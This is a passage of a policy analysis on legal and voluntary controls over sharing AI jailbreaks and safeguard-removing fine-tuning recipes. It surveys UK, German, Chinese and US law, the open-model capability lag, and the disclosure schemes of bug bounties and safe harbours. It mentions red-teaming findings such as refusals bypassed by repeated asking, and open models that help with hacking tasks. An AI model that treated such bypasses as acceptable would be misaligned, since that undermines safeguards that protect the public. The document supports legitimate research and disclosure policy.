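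The refusal still helped researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls the reasoning "actually good news", because the office found that common testing methods do not by themselves break the law. It should also protect people who share jailbreaks, since the trafficking ban uses the same definitions of circumvention and access control. However, courts don't have to follow the office, and Perlmutter repeatedly said the evidence before her was thin.

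If Congress wanted a version of section 1201 for AI safeguards, it would have to define bypassing them. This is simple for a DVD, which is either encrypted or not. A study that Perlmutter cited found that OpenAI's filters missed 60% of requests for phishing content even when nobody tried to evade them. Under such a law, it would be hard to say whether the people who wrote those requests had bypassed anything.

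### Offences for supplying hacking tools

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to criminalise the supply of hacking tools "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, intercepting data or disrupting systems. It also covers passwords and similar data. Supply is an offence only if the supplier acts intentionally and without right, and intends someone to use the item for one of those offences. The treaty expressly excludes authorised testing and protection of computer systems. Countries can opt out of most of the article, but not the part on selling and distributing passwords.

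Britain's offence is broader. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to supply an "article" intending it to be used for a computer offence, or believing that it is likely to be. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", so a text file containing a jailbreak would count as one. The maximum sentence is two years.

Whether the posted prompt's author has committed this offence would depend on what she expected readers to do with it. Using the prompt to get insults or weapons information out of a chatbot is probably not a computer offence, although a prosecutor might argue that breaking the company's terms makes the access unauthorised. Using it to write malware and break into a hospital's network would be a computer offence. If she believed some reader was likely to do this, the wording of the offence could cover her even if she hoped nobody would.

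For public posts, asking whether the poster believed misuse was likely has the same weakness as asking whether they knew it was possible. British prosecutors deal with this by following guidance to consider, for instance, whether the developer made the tool solely for crime and whether many people use it lawfully.

The known British cases mostly involve people who served criminals. Goncalo Esteves, who received a two-year sentence in 2018, ran a website where customers could check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and sold software for disguising it. A close equivalent would be a paid service that helps people planning cyberattacks test jailbreaks against a model's filters. The same service for developers would use identical software, so a prosecutor would have to rely on evidence about the customers and the advertising.

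Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since 2007, covers passwords and computer programs whose purpose is to commit certain computer offences. It now carries up to two years in prison. Many security tools serve both attackers and defenders, so some German researchers took exploit code offline or moved it to servers abroad.

In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear complaints about the country's law on hacking tools from a security company's manager, a professor and a computer user, because the law did not threaten their ordinary work. The judges read it to cover only programs that someone had developed or altered with a criminal purpose, not every program that criminals might find useful. That purpose had to be visible in the program or the way it was offered.

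On this reading, the training script in the fine-tuning recipe would be safe in most cases. The plain-English prompt would be safer still, and the written explanation would be outside the section, because neither is a program.

No good-faith researcher is widely known to have been convicted under either provision for sharing a tool. Researchers have had more trouble with the laws against unauthorised access. In January 2024 a court in Jülich, Germany, fined a programmer €3,000 after he used a password he had found in a company's software to look at its database and then exposed the flaw. In a 2020 industry survey, four-fifths of British security professionals said they had worried about breaking the law in their work. The survey came from groups campaigning for reform, and it covered the whole Act, so it does not show how much of the worry was about section 3A.

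These laws suggest that a jailbreak offence with a strict purpose requirement would rarely lead to researchers being prosecuted. But the German experience shows that vague wording can lead people to take useful code offline before a court has explained what the law means.

### China's rules on vulnerability reports

China controls information about software flaws more directly. Rules that took effect in September 2021 require companies to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may report flaws to the manufacturer, and the rules encourage but do not require them to tell the government.

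Most of the limits on researchers concern publication. They generally may not publish a flaw before the manufacturer has a fix, unless they have discussed the need for early publication with the manufacturer and the ministry. They may not release programs made specifically to exploit flaws. They also may not give unpublished information about a flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer.

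If officials applied similar rules to jailbreaks, posting the prompt would be illegal until the developer had fixed the weakness it exploits. The evaluator could send her jailbreaks to a foreign developer but not to her foreign colleague. The rules would suit the fine-tuning recipe less well, because developers can't patch the weakness it exploits, so a ban that lasted until they did would in effect be permanent.

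The Log4Shell case gave companies an early sign that, under the rules, officials expected to hear about flaws promptly. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American organisation behind Log4j, in November 2021. The rules allow such reports to the manufacturer, but Alibaba Cloud had not told the ministry promptly, and the ministry suspended the company from an information-sharing partnership for six months.

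Early reports of flaws can also help a government attack other countries. The Atlantic Council reported in 2023 that the ministry shared its information about flaws with bodies connected to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state hackers' growing use of zero-day exploits was probably linked to the rules. The timing is consistent with that link, but the hackers had other sources of flaws, and neither report could show how many attacks began with a mandatory notice.

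A similar concern would apply to any government that collected jailbreaks. An agency that received all new jailbreaks before developers had fixed them could report them to the developers or keep the best ones for its own use. The notice rule that BIS once used for encryption code would work for jailbreaks only if researchers trusted the agency to report them.

### Britain's offences on AI abuse images

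The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is the existing law closest to a ban on jailbreaks and fine-tuning recipes. Section 72 makes it an offence in England and Wales to produce, alter, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating child sexual abuse images or "facilitating" their creation. Other sections create matching offences for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The maximum sentence is five years.

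The word "thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". The clearest case is a model or adapter trained on abuse images. A prompt written to make an ordinary image model produce such images also appears to fit, because it is electronic information made for that use. So does a dataset or script for training a model on abuse images.

The government describes the offence more narrowly. Its factsheet, also titled *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to create this material and will not criminalise AI developers. Prosecutors may therefore never use it against someone who shares only a prompt, though the wording would allow them to try.

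A general-purpose jailbreak is less likely to qualify, since its author didn't make it for abuse images. The posted prompt would almost certainly not qualify, because it targets a chatbot. A recipe that removes every refusal from an image model would be a difficult case if its author knew many users wanted it for abuse images but never mentioned that use.

Defendants have several defences, but they must prove them. A person who possesses or supplies a generator can show that they did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what it was. Someone who received one without asking has a defence to possession if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Other defences cover the intelligence agencies, the online safety functions of Ofcom, the communications regulator, and work to prevent, detect or investigate crime. Internet companies are not liable for simply carrying the material, or for hosting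 it if they did not know what it was and promptly removed it once they did.

The Act has no general defence for research. According to the factsheet, a minister can permit chosen organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing what models can do. An evaluator in this area would need to belong to one of those organisations or prove that her work was for preventing crime. Officials therefore approve testers in advance and don't have to examine each prompt.

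Possessing an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children has been an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 2015. That offence did not cover guides to making AI abuse images. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse material from the internet, found such guides circulating, including one on training models with existing abuse images. Section 75 extends the offence to advice on creating abuse images, and section 76 creates an equivalent for Scotland.

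Possessing an abuse manual carries up to three years in prison. A person has a defence if they had a legitimate reason for having the manual, if they had not read it and had no reason to suspect its contents, or if someone sent it to them unasked and they did not keep it too long. A prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the person planned to follow the instructions.

Parliament completed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, but sections 72 and 75 apply only once ministers make regulations under section 255 to start them. The law firm DWF's guide for police forces, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), reports that the first regulations brought only certain parts of the Act into force on 29 June. In August the official text still marked sections 72 and 75 as not yet in force, so courts have not yet interpreted "thing" or "facilitating".

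This law is easier to justify than a ban on jailbreaks in general because the result is illegal in Britain whoever makes it. Nobody has to judge whether an answer was useful to a defender or how much it added to other tools. But when a jailbreak gets a model to find software flaws, both criminals and security teams may want the output, and the same is true of many answers about viruses. Britain's approach would therefore extend best to recipes whose only realistic use is a serious crime.

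The United States could not copy it unchanged. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that appeared to show child abuse but involved no real child and were not necessarily obscene. An American offence would have to be limited to tools for making images that the First Amendment does not protect, such as obscene ones or those that use a real child's likeness. An offence that punished people for possessing a written guide, without requiring a criminal purpose, would be even harder to defend.

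### Bills in the United States

No federal or state bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to target people who distribute jailbreaks or remove a model's safeguards. None of the bills on consumer protection and AI developers in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) does so, but the tracker covers selected bills up to 3 August and could be missing a minor or more recent proposal.

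The closest federal bill is the AI Labeling Act of 2026, which senators have introduced but not passed. It would require labels on certain AI-generated content and ban products and services for removing or faking them, with exemptions for education, nonprofit libraries and AI companies' internal use. Its structure resembles that of section 1201, but it protects labels. A machine can check whether a label is still there, which is much easier than checking whether a safeguard still works.

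Some proposals target tools that make intimate images. Britain's government added an offence of making or supplying "purported intimate image generators" to its bill in February 2026, according to a memorandum by the Home Office and Ministry of Justice (2026). In April the Minnesota House passed a bill against "nudification" tools, which use AI to depict a person's intimate parts without consent, and sent it to the state Senate. The bill would apply to the owners of websites, apps and programs that let people use these tools, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 24 2026* (2026). A person who posted instructions for making an ordinary image model do the same thing would not obviously be covered.

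Other federal bills would regulate developers. Steptoe lists the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to cut off users or shut a system down, and the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under either bill, a serious jailbreak could lead to an order against the company whose model it works on, as one did in June, but the person who shared it would face no new rules.

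## Enforcement, and controlled disclosure as an alternative

If Congress or BIS restricted the sharing of jailbreaks and fine-tuning recipes, and the courts upheld the restriction, its effect on misuse would depend on who obeyed it and what attackers could get elsewhere. AI companies and researchers already limit sharing through contracts, reward schemes and professional habit, so a new rule would help only if it added to those limits.

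### Who would comply

Organisations that are easy to find and have something to lose would mostly comply. Companies and universities already have export-control staff, and the Roth case showed academics that they can go to prison for export violations. Conference organisers could ask authors for proof of a licence, and hosting platforms would probably remove any file that an official complained about. People in this position often comply before the law is clear. Defense Distributed took down its gun files after receiving a letter, and German researchers withdrew exploit code before a court had explained the law.

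Anonymous authors are harder to reach. The person who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 soon after its release uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Pliny also posted a file that supposedly contained the model's internal instructions, and Anthropic denied that the posts proved a real jailbreak. Investigators might trace such an account through the platform, but they would have to do the same for every other poster.

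American export law mostly does not cover foreign authors. A Brazilian who writes a jailbreak in São Paulo and posts it there has not exported anything from the United States.

The rule would therefore mainly affect careful people within reach of American law, many of whom would tell the developer before publishing even without it. It would change the behaviour only of people who would ignore a developer's request but obey a law. Nobody seems to have estimated how many such people there are.

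Even if they all complied, other people could copy or rediscover the text. Users had downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times before the State Department's letter arrived. FAR.AI's $58 jailbreak shows how cheaply someone can find a substitute when a model is poorly guarded.

### The gap between open and closed models

An attacker can also wait for an open-weight model to catch up with the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true gap could be wider, because developers of closed models may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

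Epoch AI, a research group, found a similar average gap of four months for early 2026. The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. UK AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. A full attack on one of the networks requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier, although neither finished and the network had no active defenders.

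Barry's later estimate for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a different set of tests, so it doesn't show whether the gap has widened since July. The newest closed models are still clearly ahead. UK AISI and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, found in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that Kimi K3 performed significantly worse than those models on hacking tasks.

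These figures suggest a rough limit on what a rule about closed-model jailbreaks could achieve. If open models keep catching up at this pace, whatever a jailbreak unlocks today will be available without one in about three to seven months. The estimate is least reliable for the most dangerous abilities. UK AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026, and its tests don't cover biology.

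The leading open models also have weak safeguards. Kimi K3 helped with exploits and offensive operations "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks it was given.

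A fine-tuning recipe adds little to a model that rarely refuses. Controlling recipes would matter more for an open model with strong refusal training and abilities that attackers can't get elsewhere. None of these three models fits that description for cyberattacks.

American rules have little influence over when Chinese companies publish their models. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order on Fable 5 and promoted it as a model without borders. They say the timing was no coincidence, which may be true of the announcement, but Z.ai must have started training the model long before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models made up under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models, in late 2024, and about 61% of usage among its top models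 in 2026.

### What a leaky rule could still achieve

The best argument for a rule that many people evade is that it could give defenders more time. UK AISI describes the lag in open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. Keeping a jailbreak private for a few weeks can help similarly. Anthropic blocked the technique behind the June order in less than three weeks, so an attacker who learned of it afterwards could do little with it. But the delay is useful only if the developer acts, and xAI apparently did nothing with the report Barton-Cooper sent it. For a fine-tuning recipe, a delay can instead give other people time to fix vulnerable software or improve screening of DNA orders.

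A rule could also make misuse harder for beginners, who need finished prompts because they can't build new jailbreaks from known parts as experts can. If large platforms removed those prompts, beginners would have to find a private group or pay someone. This is plausible, but no published study seems to have measured whether such removals reduce misuse. The removals would also have to be thorough, since FAR.AI found that a simple search turns up useful material.

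People who sell jailbreaks or access to altered models are easier to act against than people who share them for free. Sellers have to advertise, deal with customers and take payment, which leaves evidence of who they are and what they knew about their customers' plans. British prosecutors used their hacking-tools offence against one such seller, Goncalo Esteves, who helped criminals hide malware from antivirus programs. A law against knowingly helping criminals would be enough for such cases, without a licence requirement for everyone who publishes.

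### Costs of a sharing rule

Much of the burden would fall on evaluators who work with foreign colleagues. Because of the deemed-export rule, some already have to consider licences for conversations inside the United States. Bloomfield and colleagues write that a company whose tests may involve controlled biology can delay its product while it waits for a licence, use only American testers, or risk breaking the law. They also point out that researchers in the United States, Switzerland and Britain worked together on a recent paper that found weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped fix them. A rule that also covered jailbreaks could extend the problem to tests that reveal nothing about weapons.

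Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American AI laboratories were born abroad. Export controls would affect a smaller share, since many of these employees are now citizens or permanent residents, whom export law does not treat as foreign. Still, a laboratory would have to sort its staff by immigration status before a team could discuss a new jailbreak.

There is less evidence about how much research such rules have stopped. OpenAI has complained to the White House about export controls on testing, and Bloomfield and colleagues make a convincing legal case that careful companies should worry, but neither counts the tests that were abandoned or delayed. The Copyright Office had the same difficulty in 2024 with the evidence about section 1201.

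Licensing officers would also have trouble judging prompts, such as the one behind the June order. Lyons (2026), in *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt*, reported that Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had read the findings and thought the prompt was just a three-word request to repair code, not a jailbreak. Officials and Anthropic had the full report and still disagreed about how serious the findings were. To decide, an officer with only the prompt would have had to run it on the model and ask a hacking expert to assess the answer. CAISI has the staff to do this for a few important cases, but probably not for every forum post.

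Banning a text would also draw attention to it. Jailbreak claims are often exaggerated, and outsiders could not easily tell whether Pliny's posts about Fable 5 showed a real bypass. If BIS had demanded their removal, readers would have taken that as official confirmation that the method worked. Officials could reduce this problem by privately asking a platform to remove a text, but then outsiders could not check whether the request was justified.

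Acting against the model instead, as Commerce did in June, has its own security drawback. EFF cites an open letter in which security experts complained that the June order kept defenders from using the best models to find flaws before attackers did.

### How companies already limit sharing

Most leading AI companies forbid jailbreaking in their terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) says that researchers may not jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. A company can enforce its terms within minutes by closing an account, but this doesn't remove prompts already posted or stop people from fine-tuning a downloaded model, which doesn't require an account.

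Companies also pay people to report flaws privately. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a company that runs such schemes for others, for reporting possible cyber jailbreaks of the model. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and that it would start deploying defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it had confirmed their severity.

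Anthropic's June commitments to the government also cover reports. The company will show officials its findings about misuse before publishing them, and take part in a clearinghouse that the executive order of 2 June created for sharing software vulnerabilities among agencies. These are voluntary promises by one company, so a jailbreak reported to another developer may never reach the government.

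Developers can also restrict access to the model itself. Only selected partners can use Mythos 5, so most people who have a jailbreak for it cannot use it. On Fable 5, Anthropic tries to block high-risk security work, including much routine professional work, until it has a better way to limit access to people it trusts. Vetted access would let professionals do this work without making a jailbreak public. It would also let the company or the government decide who counts as a professional, as happened with the list of approved partners in June.

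Researchers and journalists often withhold details by choice. VPNCentral described Pliny's methods in general terms but left out the harmful outputs and the operational steps. Barton-Cooper also redacted part of what he sent to xAI. These habits depend on individual judgement and have little influence on anyone who posts jailbreaks for attention.

### A bug bounty step by step

A bug bounty is a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information about biological threats, and works as follows:

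1. A researcher applies through HackerOne. If Anthropic accepts her, she signs a non-disclosure agreement.
2. Anthropic gives her free access to a version of its most advanced model with the current safeguards, along with a set of harmful biology questions.
3. She looks for one technique that gets detailed answers to many of the questions, and reports it privately.
4. Anthropic grades the answers against an internal scale and pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It decides alone whether a report qualifies.
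5. She may tell the public that the programme exists and that she takes part. She needs Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one that the company has already fixed.

The programme sets no date after which she can publish without permission. She also can't reveal the questions, details of the safeguards or the names of other participants. Anthropic may indefinitely use, share and publish everything she submits. The restrictions on her protect the public while a jailbreak still works. They are harder to justify after a fix, when other researchers could learn from the technique and readers could judge how well the safeguards had worked.

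Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws more openly. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), the company says it fully supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asks only to coordinate the timing. But researchers must wait for written notice from Anthropic before telling anyone else, and the policy sets no deadline for that notice.

Legal protection also differs between the two kinds of research. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for software flaws in good faith, but the promise doesn't cover adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 also exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them. Participants in the jailbreak programme have permission to test the model, but the programme's public terms don't include a promise about legal action. Someone outside the programme can report a universal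 jailbreak about biological threats through the form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*.

The person who wrote the posted prompt could have used one of these channels if her jailbreak worked on Claude and was serious enough. For other companies' models, she might have had no such option. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws. Only 11 companies mentioned jailbreaks, and three of those accepted them as eligible reports. Google excluded them partly on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely.

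The 36% figure makes the leading developers look worse than they are, because the sample includes many small companies and sellers of data tools. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel. Still, an author has less reason to keep her jailbreak private if the company won't accept her report.

The fine-tuning recipe hardly fits a bug bounty, because the developer can't patch models that people have already downloaded. The evaluator could join Anthropic's programme, but she would then need the company's permission to share its questions with her colleague, even if she had an export licence or didn't need one. Piao and colleagues also found that some companies exclude people from certain countries or cite export restrictions in their rules.

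### Safe harbours and shared reports

A safe harbour is a promise not to penalise people who follow stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) called on AI companies to make two such promises to good-faith researchers. A legal safe harbour would protect researchers from lawsuits, and a technical one would stop companies from closing their accounts. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea. In 2025, Stanford HAI reported that none of the seven major developers reviewed offered comprehensive protection.

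In January, HackerOne (2026) turned part of the proposal into a standard statement. A company that adopts it authorises good-faith research on its AI systems, including attempts to get past their safety measures, and promises not to sue. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over authorised work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's 2022 policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research doesn't necessarily cover all AI research.

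HackerOne's guidance is that a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, or withdraw protection afterwards. The 2024 proposal had criticised Meta and Anthropic for reserving that decision for themselves, and Anthropic's bounty rules still reserved it for the company in May 2026. Adoption is voluntary, and a safe harbour that only rules out lawsuits would not have helped the researcher whose accounts Midjourney closed.

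A company also can't make promises for anyone else. GitHub, the code-hosting company, warns researchers that its safe harbour does not bind third parties. Those include the government, so no company can exempt the evaluator from needing an export licence. For that, she needs BIS and the State Department to act. Besides the exceptions described earlier, Bloomfield and colleagues want both agencies to guarantee response times for licence requests about safety tests, and to extend the changes to chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, which evaluators usually run alongside the biological ones.

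Other proposals would change who receives a report. Because some jailbreaks work on several companies' models, Longpre and Appel argued in 2025 for a coordinated way to send flaw reports to every affected developer. In its general policy, Anthropic asks researchers to report a shared flaw separately to each company and says it will never restrict such reports. The terms of its jailbreak programme seem to conflict with this, since participants may not disclose a jailbreak outside the programme without consent. Anthropic could remove the conflict by giving participants standing permission to warn other developers.

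A shared system would need limits on what it stores and who can see it. A database of working jailbreaks would be valuable to thieves, and companies might worry about revealing their models' weaknesses to rivals. A coordinator could send each developer only the reports that affect its models and delete the working prompts after a fix.

### Who decides what the public learns

The main objection to private reporting is that the company with the most to lose from bad news decides when to release it. Stanford HAI says that without independent tests, AI companies "grade their own homework". A confidentiality agreement with a private company doesn't violate the First Amendment, and nobody has to sign one. But a researcher who refuses may have no permission to test the model, because the terms of service forbid jailbreaking. If she tests it anyway, she risks losing her account and possibly being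 sued.

The companies' best reply is that an outsider can't always tell when publication is safe, because a jailbreak may still work after a partial fix or on another developer's model. That supports delaying publication, but not keeping every jailbreak secret permanently.

Many software security researchers give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to fix a flaw, then publish the flaw even if it hasn't been fixed. A similar deadline could apply to jailbreaks. After it passed, researchers could publish the type of attack, the harm it allowed and how the company responded, but keep the exact prompt private for as long as it worked. For a fine-tuning recipe, they might publish test results from the altered model and never release the files.

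Readers could not check the result without the prompt, so an outside tester would still have to confirm it. In June, Moussouris told Lyons that she was the only outside expert to have read the findings behind the order on Fable 5. Customers who lost the model had to rely on conflicting accounts from her, Anthropic and the government.
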